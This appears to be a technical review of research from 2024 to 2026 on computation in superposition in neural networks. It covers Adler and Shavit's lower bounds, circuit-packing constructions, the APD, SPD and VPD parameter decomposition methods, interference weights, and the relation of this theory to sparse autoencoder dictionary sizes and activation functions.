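In September 2024, a month after Hänni and colleagues' paper, Adler and Shavit (2024) published the first lower bounds for computation in superposition in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, which they revised in February 2026. These bounds bear on whether a better design could emulate circuits much wider than d^1.5.

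They consider a network with a fixed design, so that only its weights determine which task it performs. A task is an ordered list of F′ outputs, each the AND of two chosen inputs. Even if the F′ pairs are fixed, there are F′! ways to assign them to the outputs. Each assignment is a different task and needs different weights. Since B bits can distinguish at most 2ᴮ sets of weights, the weights must take up at least

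log₂(F′!) ≈ F′·log₂ F′

bits. For a million outputs the exact figure is about 18.5 million bits.

Adler and Shavit convert a lower bound on bits into one on neurons by assuming that the weights form a fixed number of d × d matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight. Under this assumption, d² must be at least proportional to F′·log F′, so the network needs at least on the order of √(F′·log F′) neurons. With a single matrix of eight-bit weights, a million outputs require at least 1,520 neurons. Conversely, d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d freely chosen outputs.

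The argument places no conditions on the activation function or the network's internal workings. It also holds if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is below one half. Counting only tasks that differ on more than twice that share of inputs still shows that about F′·log F′ bits are necessary. The test inputs have to activate the chosen pairs, because on most other inputs every AND is 0 and a network that always outputs 0 would score well.

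The same bound applies when the network computes no logic and only copies F′ features to F′ outputs in a chosen order. The bound therefore comes from the freedom to route any feature to any output, and computing an AND adds little to it.

### A construction close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that perform any such task with about √F′·log F′ neurons. Ignoring constants, this is √(log F′) times their lower bound, or about 3.7 times for a million outputs.

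The best design depends on how many outputs each input influences. An input is light if it appears in at most F′^(1/4) outputs, about 32 for a million outputs, and heavy otherwise.

Each output with two light inputs gets its own channel, a random set of neurons whose size is proportional to log F′. The network sends both inputs to every neuron in the channel, and each neuron computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1). The network then averages over the channel and writes the result to a new random set of neurons for the next layer. The reading and writing steps combine into d × d matrices, so the network doesn't need a separate neuron for each feature.

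The fourth root comes from accidental overlaps. A light input reaches at most about F′^(1/4)·log F′ neurons. Two such inputs share about

(F′^(1/4)·log F′)² / (√F′·log F′) = log F′

neurons by chance, which is no more than the size of one channel. If inputs had more outputs than this, the accidental overlaps would drown the intended ones.

There can be only a few heavy inputs, because each appears in many of the F′ outputs. Each heavy input gets a fixed random set of neurons, as in universal AND, and the neurons shared by two sets carry the AND of those two inputs. Outputs with one heavy and one light input combine this design with the one for light inputs. Inputs that appear in more than √F′ of these mixed outputs get neurons of their own. Two such inputs active together would produce many false signals in this part of the network, so an extra neuron detects when this happens and switches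 that part off. Another part computes the AND of those two inputs.

After each stage, two steps of ReLUs turn values below ¼ into exactly 0 and values above ¾ into exactly 1, so errors cannot build up, however many stages follow. The construction is random, but its builder can ensure that the finished network is correct on every permitted input by testing every pair of active inputs and starting again if one fails.

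However, those inputs can have only two active features. Allowing s active features multiplies the width by about s·2ˢ·log F. For s = 10, this factor is more than 10,000 before including the logarithm, compared with 100 in Hänni and colleagues' theorem. The near-quadratic capacity therefore applies only to extremely sparse inputs.

Some limit on s, the number of active features, is probably unavoidable. The computer scientist Ryan Williams pointed out to Adler and Shavit that a single layer with noticeably fewer neurons than outputs would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture if it worked for every s. This widely believed conjecture is, roughly, that no algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection much faster than by checking all pairs.

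### Why universal AND needs fewer neurons

Universal AND seems to violate the lower bound, since a layer whose width grows only like a power of log F can compute all F(F − 1)/2 ANDs. Adler and Shavit's explanation is that the first version of universal AND did not have its inputs and outputs in superposition. This cannot fully explain the conflict, because their bound on the number of bits applies whether or not anything is in superposition.

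The more important difference is that universal AND is a single task. Its weights never have to select particular pairs or order them, so the counting argument behind the lower bound does not apply. Someone selects a particular AND later, by choosing its read-off, and the layer's width does not include the read-offs. If the next layer had to receive a chosen list of ANDs in a chosen order, the weights would have to specify that list, and the lower bound would apply.

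The table compares the widths for F′ outputs or stored features. It leaves out constants and treats s and ε as fixed.

| Task | Width | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Store F′ features | log F′ | Every s-sparse input |
| AND of every pair, with F′ pairs in total | A power of log F′ | Every s-sparse input |
| Any F′ chosen ANDs, lower bound | √(F′·log F′) | Applies even if a fixed share of answers may be wrong |
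| Any F′ chosen ANDs, Adler and Shavit's construction | √F′·log F′ | Every input with at most two active features |
| Any sparse circuit with F′ gates per layer, Hänni and colleagues | F′^(2/3), times powers of log F′ | Nearly every s-sparse input |

Storing features takes exponentially less width than computing freely chosen ones. Doubling the number of stored features adds a fixed number of dimensions, while doubling the number of chosen ANDs multiplies the necessary width by at least 1.4. Shi and colleagues state this gap only for families of tasks, which is the right restriction because universal AND needs so little width. The gap also depends on s being fixed. If every feature is active with a fixed probability, even storage needs a width proportional to the number of features, by the 2022 argument from compressed sensing.

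### Why one design reaches d^1.5 and the other nearly d²

For freely chosen tasks, Hänni and colleagues' construction handles about d^1.5 outputs, and Adler and Shavit's handles nearly d². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) attributes the difference to what each design preserves between layers. Hänni and colleagues keep every feature readable to within a small error. Linear read-offs have an unavoidable error of about 1/√d, and the correction layer tolerates errors up to about d^(1/4)/√F, so the error reaches the tolerance at F = d^1.5. Adler and Shavit instead restore exact zeros and ones, so their design does not need small read-off errors. The exponent 1.5 is therefore a limit of Hänni and colleagues' design and does not rule out better ones.

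Both designs round their neurons, but they differ in ℓ, the number of neurons each feature writes to. Each neuron receives input from about Fℓ/d features. The average squared read-off error is about 1/d in both designs, so the typical error in each neuron is √(Fℓ)/d. Hänni and colleagues use ℓ ≈ √d, which keeps the error small up to F ≈ d^1.5. Adler and Shavit use ℓ ≈ log F, which raises the limit to nearly d².

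When features are written to fewer neurons, those that share a neuron interfere more. Two features that share a single neuron interfere by 1/ℓ, which in the example with a million neurons is 0.002 for ℓ = 500 but about 0.07 for ℓ = 14. A threshold at ½ still works with interference of 0.07, but that is too large for a theorem that guarantees small errors for every feature.

Most of Borobia and colleagues' paper is about the unavoidable error. For any linear read-offs, scaled so that each returns 1 for its own feature, the average squared interference is at least the square of the Welch bound. Random directions came within 0.05% of this floor in all seven of the paper's comparisons, so a value close to it does not show that training has arranged the features well. Using the same d perpendicular directions several times reaches the floor exactly, although no decoder could then tell the duplicates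 apart.

They also measured 24 published SAE dictionaries and 16 weight matrices from MLP layers. All 40 had more interference than random directions of the same shape, by about 0.6% to 20%. For one small language model, they compared SAEs trained on the model with SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy. The copy's dictionaries stayed within 0.65% of the floor in all ten layers, so the excess seems to come from what the model had learned, though the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

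An average excess of 20% hardly affects the capacity formulas, but individual features can do much worse. In all 40 cases, some feature provably became impossible to detect linearly with 4 to 40 fewer active features than for random directions.

### Random inputs and unlucky inputs

The width needed for a guarantee also depends on which inputs it covers. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculated this precisely for a simple case. They store F features along random directions, activate a random set of s features, and compute the AND of each pair with a threshold unit that adds the two features' read-offs and compares the sum with a cut-off. The sum should be 2 if both features are active and at most 1 otherwise, so 1.5 is the obvious cut-off.

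They consider two goals, that the expected number of wrong outputs approaches zero, or that all outputs are correct with a probability approaching one. For a million features with ten active, their formulas give roughly these widths:

| Goal | Cut-off at 1.5 | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors near zero | 2,580 | 1,520 |
| All outputs very likely correct | 2,190 | 1,370 |

The best cut-off is above 1.5 because far more pairs have one active feature than have two, so there are more chances for a false alarm than for a miss.

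The two goals differ because errors come in groups. If one inactive feature has a very high read-off, its AND with each of the ten active features may be wrong. This can be rare enough to leave the probability of a perfect result almost unchanged, but it adds as many as ten errors when it happens.

The geometry in the paper's title describes the same effect. The pairs reuse ten active and about a million inactive read-offs, and each group has its own typical maximum, so the extreme combinations fill only a rectangle. If every pair had its own independent read-offs, they would fill a disc containing that rectangle.

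Both goals assume that the active features are random, so neither covers every input. The width therefore grows only in proportion to s times a logarithm, as in Vompa's result for reading single features, whereas it grows almost as fast as s² for linear read-offs that must work on every input.

These widths don't contradict Adler and Shavit's lower bound either, because Li and colleagues count only the dimensions of the stored vector, and each of the 5 × 10¹¹ ANDs has its own threshold unit.

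### Limits on pruning and distillation

People compress trained networks by pruning (removing weights), quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits) or distillation (training a smaller network to imitate a larger one). Adler and Shavit argue that their bound limits all three, because it depends only on how many bits describe the final network.

A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits. By the counting argument, it can compute at most about 3.7 billion freely chosen ANDs. With 4 bits per weight, the limit drops to slightly under a billion. A pruned network also has to use some of its bits to record which weights remain.

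Adler and Shavit conclude from their bounds that a network's parameter count is a good estimate of how many features it computes. The lower bound supports using the parameter count only as an upper limit, since a network can have many parameters and compute few features.

The consequences are weaker for a particular trained model. The bound applies to almost all tasks in a large family, but any single task may have a much shorter description, and universal AND is an extreme example. If a language model's features combine in regular patterns, compression could exploit those patterns to go below the bound. The bound also assumes that the smaller network must still compute every output. A pruned model that loses some rare features has a smaller task and so a lower limit.

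The proven minimum also depends on whether the outputs must come in a fixed order. If the network may output its ANDs in any order and make some mistakes, the minimum falls from about F′·log F′ bits to a constant multiple of F′. This lower bound is proven only for tasks that use at most half of all possible pairs.

Adler and Shavit accept that a trained language model is only one function, but reply that its architecture had to be capable of learning many others. They suggest that if training on many different shufflings of a text's words produced a substantially different model each time, the architecture would need on the order of r·log r bits for a text of r words. They do not prove that the models would differ this much. Even if the models did, the result would limit how small an architecture can be before training, and a particular model could still be compressible afterwards.

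## Packing small networks into one, and decomposing weights, 2024 to 2026

Real computations are more varied than ANDs, and many take several steps. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, October 2024) therefore replaced the logic gates with small networks that could carry out any task. The work took place at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation where a team was already trying to do the reverse and split a trained network into its parts.

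### Many small networks in a large one

Suppose T small networks each have m neurons per layer, and one large network has d neurons per layer. If d is at least Tm, each small network can have its own neurons in the large one. Bushnaq and Mendel asked how many small networks would fit if they shared neurons and at most s of the networks were active (received a nonzero input) at once.

In their construction, about log d neurons of the large network copy each neuron of a small one. Averaging over these copies recovers the right value even when another active small network disturbs a few of them. Each small network also stores its values between layers in its own random part of the residual stream. These parts overlap slightly, which causes most of the interference.

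If the residual stream is as wide as the MLP layers, the interference in one layer stays small as long as T, the number of small networks, is below about d²/(s·m²), up to constants and logarithms. A layer has on the order of d² weights in the large network and m² in a small one, so the limit depends on the number of parameters, not the number of neurons. With d = 10,000 and m = 10, giving each small network its own neurons would allow 1,000 of them. Under the formula, the limit would be about 1,000,000/s, before accounting for the omitted constants and logarithms.

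Bushnaq and Mendel doubt that any construction could exceed this parameter limit, because the weights have to specify every small network. Adler and Shavit published a similar counting argument a month earlier. A network therefore can't carry out more independent operations than it has parameters, even though it may represent more features than it has dimensions.

Bushnaq and Mendel also drew tentative conclusions for interpretability. A small network could spread over several layers of the large one, so a single layer's activations might contain many half-finished results. The weights might be easier to take apart, because in this construction they are a sum of contributions, one from each small network. However, nobody knew whether real data were sparse in a way that would lead training to produce such small networks.

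### An error that grew with every layer

Linda Linsefors, an independent researcher, found that the construction worked for one layer but that the noise grew too much in deeper networks. This happened because the large network's output weights, which write results back to the residual stream, contained a read-out for every small network, including the inactive ones. An inactive network should output zero, but it shares neurons with active ones, so it outputs a small error.

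Each small network picks up only about √(m/d) of each such error. But T random errors add up to about √T times a single one, so every layer multiplies the error by about √(Tm/d). This factor is above 1 whenever the small networks together have more neurons than the large one (Tm > d). If they have ten times as many, an error of 0.01 grows to 1 in four layers.

*Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, June 2025) gives a repaired version without a residual stream. This version copies each neuron of a small network to a fixed number of neurons in the large one, and arranges the copies so that two neurons from different small networks share at most one neuron in the large network. It uses a new random arrangement at each layer so that the same small networks don't repeatedly interfere with each other.

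The repair also requires each small network to tolerate some noise while it is inactive. The inputs to its ReLUs must stay below zero despite small errors, so that the ReLUs return exactly 0. Errors can then pass only through neurons that some active network is using. The flat part of the ReLU thus removes small errors, as the rounding step does in Hänni and colleagues' error correction.

The typical errors, up to constants, are:

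| Layer | Inactive small networks | Active small networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(sm/d) | √((s − 1)m/d) |
| l, from 2 onward | √(sm/d) | (m/d)·√((l − 1)sT) |

The last entry follows from the error on inactive networks. Each of the roughly T inactive networks has a squared error of about sm/d, and an active network picks up a fraction m/d of it. Together they add about sTm²/d² to the active network's squared error per layer. With d = 10,000, m = 10, s = 2 and T = 4,000, the error on active networks is about 0.09 in layer 2 and 0.18 in layer 5.

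The repaired construction has room for about d²/(s·m²) small networks if only the typical error matters. Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate that keeping the error small on every input limits the number to about d²/(s²·m²), again ignoring logarithms. The number of small networks that a layer could merely store grows exponentially with d.

### Testing the construction by hand

The largest errors appear only in the second layer, so a toy model with a single layer of computation does not have them. Experimenters can imitate these errors by adding noise to the inputs. When Linsefors did this in preliminary experiments, the trained networks connected each task to only a few neurons, which they had not done without the noise.

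This agrees with the theory's tentative prediction that each small network should use only a small fraction of the neurons, because every connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through. The prediction isn't that neurons are rarely active. In GPT-2, about 20% of the MLP neurons are active at a time, far more than in the construction. But a pair of neurons that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has a flat output below 0 and above 1, so it can block noise while both neurons are active.

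Linsefors and Bushnaq describe their mathematics as a simple high-level account that leaves out many practical details. *Rotations in Superposition* (December 2025) tests it on a network with hand-set weights, in which each small network rotates a two-dimensional input when a condition holds. One reader took the results to show that noise switches on networks that should stay inactive. According to a comment under the post, the framework works when T(m/d)² is below 0.004, but on a laptop this leaves little room for superposition.

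Small networks have to share neurons only if T is above d/m, and the limit on T allows this only if d is more than 250 times m. At d = 10,000 and m = 10, the limit is 4,000 small networks, four times as many as would fit separately. The experiment supports the construction, but in practice the construction fits far fewer small networks than the million that the parameter count might suggest.

Later that month, *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) proposed a construction that works on a different principle. It has no noise, which makes it much easier to analyse, and it soon became a useful test case for tools that decompose networks.

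### Splitting weights into components

The pentagon from the 2022 toy models illustrates the goal of parameter decomposition. Its weight matrix W has two rows and five columns, one column for each feature. W is the sum of five matrices, each with one of these columns and zeros everywhere else. Standard matrix factorisation would return only two pieces, because W has rank 2. Parameter decomposition should find all five without being given the features.

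In January 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues at Apollo introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's weights into components. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. APD used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input, then checked whether those alone could reproduce the network's output.

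Lee Sharkey, who helped develop APD, discussed its use on two toy models in an interview with Filan (2025), the 2022 model of superposition and a "compressed computation" model. Researchers later questioned whether the second model was an example of computation in superposition. APD required a lot of computation because every component was as large as the whole network.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, reduced the computing resources needed by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads a single direction from its input and writes a single direction to its output. SPD also replaced the gradient estimates with a second network that learns to predict how important each subcomponent is. Training tests these predictions by randomly weakening subcomponents predicted to be unimportant.

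In 2026, a group mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire went further with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. For every token, the second network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a number between g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays as it is. If g is 0, VPD may remove it, keep it or weaken it by any amount, and the model's output should hardly change.

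VPD can't check every combination, so it tests random ones and uses an optimiser, called the adversary, to search for the most harmful. Two further penalties reduce the subcomponents' total importance and discourage any of them from being important too often.

Requiring every combination to work prevents a problem that affects SAEs. In the earlier example of ten words and ten subjects, an SAE did better with a separate latent for each of the 100 word-subject pairs. Using a separate piece for each pair would fail in VPD, because 99 of the 100 pieces would be unimportant on any input, and switching some of them back on would add the wrong outputs.

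### What VPD found

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on a large collection of text. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these had an importance above zero for a given token.

The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subsets. The last column gives the share of the original training that the model needed to reach the same loss.

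| Subcomponents | Prediction loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The decomposition performed much worse against the adversary. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original ones was 0.83 (identical predictions would give 0). After 320 steps it was 40, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents changed the output completely.

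Many subcomponents were easy to interpret, including some in attention, which SAEs had struggled to decompose. For example, one pair made tokens attend to recent tokens across several attention heads, and removing one of the two greatly reduced this behaviour. The researchers also edited a single subcomponent by hand, which changed the emoticons the model predicted.

The researchers compared VPD with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. VPD reconstructed the model better than conventionally trained transcoders for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the training objectives were matched, although VPD still performed better on objectives it had not been trained on. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500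 and 7,000 (counted by a different criterion from the one that gave 9,972). The number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

The group described parameter decomposition as more or less ready for use at scale when it announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) has since applied VPD and several variants to three larger language models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B.

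### Fewer subcomponents than neurons

The model has 3,072 MLP neurons in each layer, or 12,288 in total. VPD uses 9,972 subcomponents, which is fewer than the number of neurons even though it includes those for attention. In the second layer, VPD uses 848 subcomponents, of which 386 are for attention and only 462 are for the two MLP matrices.

Linsefors has cited this figure in the dispute over whether neurons are in superposition. It seems to count against computation in superposition, but a layer can compute many more features than it has subcomponents. In the universal AND example with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, the input matrix is a sum of 1,000 rank-one pieces, one for each feature. There are a tenth as many pieces as neurons, yet 499,500 ANDs can be read from the layer.

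The output matrix is no more informative, because it might pass on many overlapping features together as one linear transformation of the whole space. Each MLP matrix in this model has a rank of at most 768, so 768 subcomponents are enough for any such transformation, however many features it carries.

VPD could also have missed many rare computations, since the important subcomponents alone predict text only as well as the model did after 12% of its training. The low count shows that a substantial part of the model's behaviour can be described with fewer subcomponents than the model has neurons, but not how many functions those subcomponents compute together.

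### How much theory went into the method

APD appeared three months after the first paper on packing small networks, but Apollo was already working on the idea before that paper came out. The theory and the tool therefore developed in parallel, largely in the same group, and neither simply led to the other. There is better evidence that theory affected the design of VPD.

The clearest case is a restriction on the adversary. In theoretical models of superposed circuits, inactive circuits add small random errors that mostly cancel. If 1,000 inactive circuits each add +0.01 or −0.01, the total error is typically about 0.3 in size. An adversary that removed every negative error would raise the total to about 5, even if the decomposition were correct.

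Bushnaq and colleagues give this as their reason for not letting the adversary tailor its choice to each input. When they evaluate a decomposition, the adversary must make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs. The signs of the errors differ between inputs, so a single choice cannot exploit them all. Training uses a version that needs less compute and carries the adversary's choices over from batch to batch. This example meets the criterion that practitioners cite theory as their reason for a specific decision.

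Theory had less influence on the penalty for subcomponents that are important too often. In Gibson's construction, layers of 21 neurons hold 64 circuits, only one of which is active at a time. The circuits in each group of eight share the same neurons at one end, so the sum of their eight rank-one matrices has rank one. A decomposition could merge each group into one subcomponent without increasing the total importance, but that subcomponent would do eight different things.

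The penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens in a batch is proportional to n·log₂(1 + n). If each of the eight circuits is active on 512 tokens, the total penalty is proportional to 8 × 512 × 9, or about 37,000, when they are kept separate. Merging them raises it to 4,096 × 12, or about 49,000, a third more. Bushnaq and colleagues call Gibson's construction a clean motivating example, but they had also seen signs of such merging in real decompositions. They arrived at the formula largely by trial and error.

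The theory does not determine how many subcomponents to allow. The recommended practice is to start with too many and count how many remain in use, much as researchers doing dictionary learning try several dictionary sizes.

### Interference between weights

In the construction with small networks, a sum of weights causes errors even though each part is correct. Researchers at Anthropic studied a related problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025). If one feature writes to a shared space along direction wᵢ and another reads from it with weights rⱼ, the effective connection between them has strength rⱼ · wᵢ. Such virtual weights exist for every pair of features, even unrelated ones.

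In the 2022 toy model, for example, each feature should connect only to itself, but in the pentagon arrangement the overlaps between directions also connect it to the other four. Olah, Turner and Conerly call such unwanted connections interference weights. They define them in two main ways, as the difference between the actual weights and those an ideal larger model would have, or as weights whose removal does not increase the loss.

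They trained a model of this kind with 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they retrained it from a different random start, the useful weights matched those of the first model but the interference weights did not. In a more complicated model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful and harmful weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated them. This work offers an explanation for similar patterns that Bricken and colleagues saw in a language model in 2023.

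In the same work, Olah, Turner and Conerly question parameter decomposition's assumption that a network's weights are a sum of contributions from separate circuits. Suppose two features share one number, h = f₁ − f₂, and the network has to double both. Multiplying h by a single weight of 2 does this. If each feature had its own circuit with a weight of 2, the weights would add up to 4 instead of the 2 that is needed. One could call the shared weight a single component, but they argue that this becomes less natural when features only partly share their weights.

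In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder to find 4,096 features in its MLP layer, then calculated the virtual weights, about 331 million in total, that connect tokens, positions, features and predictions.

For each weight, they considered its effectiveness, which is the estimated change in the model's predictions if the weight is removed, and its helpfulness, which is the resulting increase in the loss. A negative helpfulness means the model would predict text better without the weight.

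One clear example came from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The strongest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful. But nearly half of a random sample of weights also had a positive average helpfulness, so keeping every helpful weight would leave far too many for people to read. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That is still about 8 million weights,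 nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better choice of features would give a sparser description.

The "utions" weight is direct evidence of interference in a trained language model, and it does not depend on whether the transcoder found the right features. However, the weight lies on the direct path from the input token to the prediction, which involves no neurons and has to represent 4,096 tokens in 256 dimensions. The example therefore supports the theory of how features share dimensions, but it is not evidence that neurons compute in superposition.

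## What dictionary builders took from the theory, 2024 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders were widely used before most of the theory of computation in superposition existed, so Hänni and colleagues addressed part of their August 2024 paper to the people who build them. They recommended making dictionaries much larger and using activation functions that remove only small errors. They expected few features to be represented by just a handful of neurons, and warned that a sparse autoencoder might find features the model never uses.

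Between April and July 2024, SAE builders published four alternatives to the ReLU encoder and trained dictionaries with millions of latents. Much of the advice therefore described changes that had already begun.

### How large should a dictionary be?

Hänni and colleagues argued that a network of width d can probably compute with about d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors. They thought dictionaries with about d² latents would do better on downstream tasks but would be hard to train. The table compares this target with the sizes of some dictionaries for models of known width. For Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, the SAE collections that Google DeepMind released in August 2024 and December 2025, it lists the largest sizes.

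| Model | Published | d | d² | Latents | Latents as a share of d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | October 2023 | 512 | 262,144 | 131,072 | 50% |
| Gemma 7B | April 2024 | 3,072 | 9.4 million | 131,072 | 1.4% |
| GPT-2 small | June 2024 | 768 | 589,824 | about 2 million | about 350% |
| Gemma 2 9B | July 2024 | 3,584 | 12.8 million | 131,072 | 1.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Gemma Scope) | August 2024 | 3,584 | 12.8 million | about 1 million | 8% |
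| Gemma 3 27B (Gemma Scope 2) | December 2025 | 5,376 | 28.9 million | about 1 million | 4% |

Only the GPT-2 dictionary reaches the target, and it appeared two months before the advice. The OpenAI study *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used this dictionary to test ways of keeping latents active. Without such measures, up to 90% of the latents stopped activating.

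The same study describes a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width, but 16 million is only about 4,096², and GPT-3 had a width of 12,288. At Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues trained a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Only about 12 million of them ever activated, which would equal d² if the model's width were about 3,500. Hänni and colleagues welcomed this work as closer to the size they had in mind.

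The builders chose their dictionary sizes for other reasons. Gao and colleagues expected GPT-4 to need many latents because of its broad abilities, and studied how reconstruction error falls as a dictionary grows. Templeton and colleagues used similar scaling laws to decide how to split their compute between more latents and longer training. Gemma Scope covers every layer of two models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million latents.

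The scaling law for GPT-4 gives no sign of a natural dictionary size. For dictionaries with 32 active latents, the fitted formula leaves about 42% of the variance unexplained at 131,072 latents and 30% at 16 million. Each doubling of the dictionary removes about 11% of the reducible error, but about 20% of the variance remains unexplained at any size. The fitted curve is smooth, whereas one might expect the improvement to level off near the model's number of features if that number were definite.

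Larger dictionaries generally scored better on other measures. In GPT-2 small, they preserved more of the model's predictions and matched more of the properties the researchers expected to find. This agrees with the advice to build bigger dictionaries, but doesn't specifically support d². Large dictionaries also left much unexplained. When the 16-million-latent reconstruction replaced GPT-4's original activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of its compute.

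The compute required is an obvious obstacle to following the advice. A dictionary with d² latents has about 2d³ weights in its encoder and decoder. That is about 900 million weights for one layer of GPT-2 small, seven times as many as in the whole model, and 92 billion for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Gao and colleagues found that the training data needed for convergence grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6. If that held, doubling d would multiply the training compute by about 18.

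The theory behind the number was also weaker than the advice suggests. Hänni and colleagues had a construction for only about d^1.5 features per layer, and took d² from the limit on how much information the weights can hold. For GPT-2 small, d^1.5 is about 21,000, so four of the six dictionaries in the table are large enough by that standard. Adler and Shavit came close to d² a month later, but only for inputs with two active features. An SAE builder also can't infer how many features a particular model has learned from a bound on what a layer could compute.

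### Thresholds instead of ReLU

The advice on activation functions followed from the stricter standard for reading features. If a network keeps every read-off within ε of the true value, a decoder only needs to remove errors smaller than ε and can leave everything else unchanged. Hänni and colleagues suggested a filter that does this for both positive and negative values, or one that keeps only the k largest values of each sign.

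A ReLU encoder cannot both filter out interference and estimate a feature's strength well, because one constant controls both when a latent activates and how strongly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a feature is active half the time. When the feature is inactive, interference from other features gives its read-off a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When it is active, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is ½.

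With a cut-off at 0, the ReLU returns the right values for the active feature but also fires on half of the inactive cases. Moving the cut-off to 1 reduces these false alarms to 16%, but the ReLU then returns the distance above 1, so its typical output is 1 instead of 2. Doubling the output corrects the average and also doubles the noise. A better function keeps the cut-off and returns the whole value:

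JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise.

The four new designs all separate the two jobs in some way.

| Design | Published | What the encoder keeps | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | April 2024 | Latents that a separate gate switches on | Shrinkage |
| ProLU | April 2024 | Values above a learned threshold | Consistent scaling, noise suppression |
| TopK | June 2024 | The k largest values | Shrinkage, direct control of sparsity |
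| JumpReLU | July 2024 | Values above a learned threshold | Fewer false alarms without shrinkage |

Shrinkage is the effect of the L1 penalty described earlier, which makes latent values too small. Gated SAEs apply the penalty only to the gate, which decides whether a latent is active, and not to the part that estimates its value. In the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 7B, a standard SAE used 27.8 latents per token on average to keep the model's prediction loss at 3.03. A Gated SAE needed 12.3 for the same loss. (The unmodified model's loss was 2.54.)

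Correcting the shrunken values of a standard SAE without changing its directions achieved only a small part of this improvement, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that most of it came from learning better directions. Human raters found Gated latents at least about as interpretable as standard ones, but the study was too small to show that they were better.

Glen Taggart's *ProLU* (2024) addresses a different problem. If a ReLU latent computes ReLU(x − 1), doubling x from 2 to 4 triples the output from 1 to 3. *ProLU* makes an active latent's output double when its input doubles, while still using a threshold to suppress noise. An earlier forum post, *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, had removed small values because, on inspection, strong activations tended to be interpretable and the weakest ones did not.

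TopK avoids the penalty. The builder chooses k, and the encoder sets all but the k largest values to zero. This makes SAEs easier to compare, but every token gets the same number of latents, however simple or complicated it is.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, returned to a learned threshold θ and replaced the L1 penalty with a fixed penalty λ for each active latent. Such a threshold is hard to train because a tiny change in θ usually leaves the loss exactly the same, so they used the values close to θ to estimate the average effect of moving it. On Gemma 2 9B, with the same number of active latents, the resulting SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs.

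The threshold in such an SAE depends on the builder's preference for sparsity, while the ε in the theory depends on the interference in the network. Suppose only one latent, with a direction of length one, can explain some part of an activation. Dropping its value z adds z² to the error, and keeping it adds λ to the sparsity penalty, so the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 0.04, the SAE drops values below 0.2 even if the interference never exceeds 0.01.

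Hänni and colleagues cited the results for Gated SAEs and ProLU as suggestive evidence for their predictions. These results are weak evidence about how networks compute, since a threshold would help recover any sparse signal from noise. The four designs also left out the most distinctive part of the suggestion, keeping large negative values as well as large positive ones.

### What the builders cited

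All four designs predate the August paper and Adler and Shavit's September paper, so their inventors could not have cited either. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* had been public since January, but the Gated and TopK papers do not cite it, and *Jumping Ahead* does not mention it in its discussion of related work.

The dictionary builders did name older sources. Conversations about k-SVD, a dictionary learning algorithm from 2006, inspired part of the work on Gated SAEs. TopK comes from a 2013 paper on autoencoders, and ProLU closely resembles an activation function published about a year later. JumpReLU got its name from a 2019 defence against adversarial attacks.

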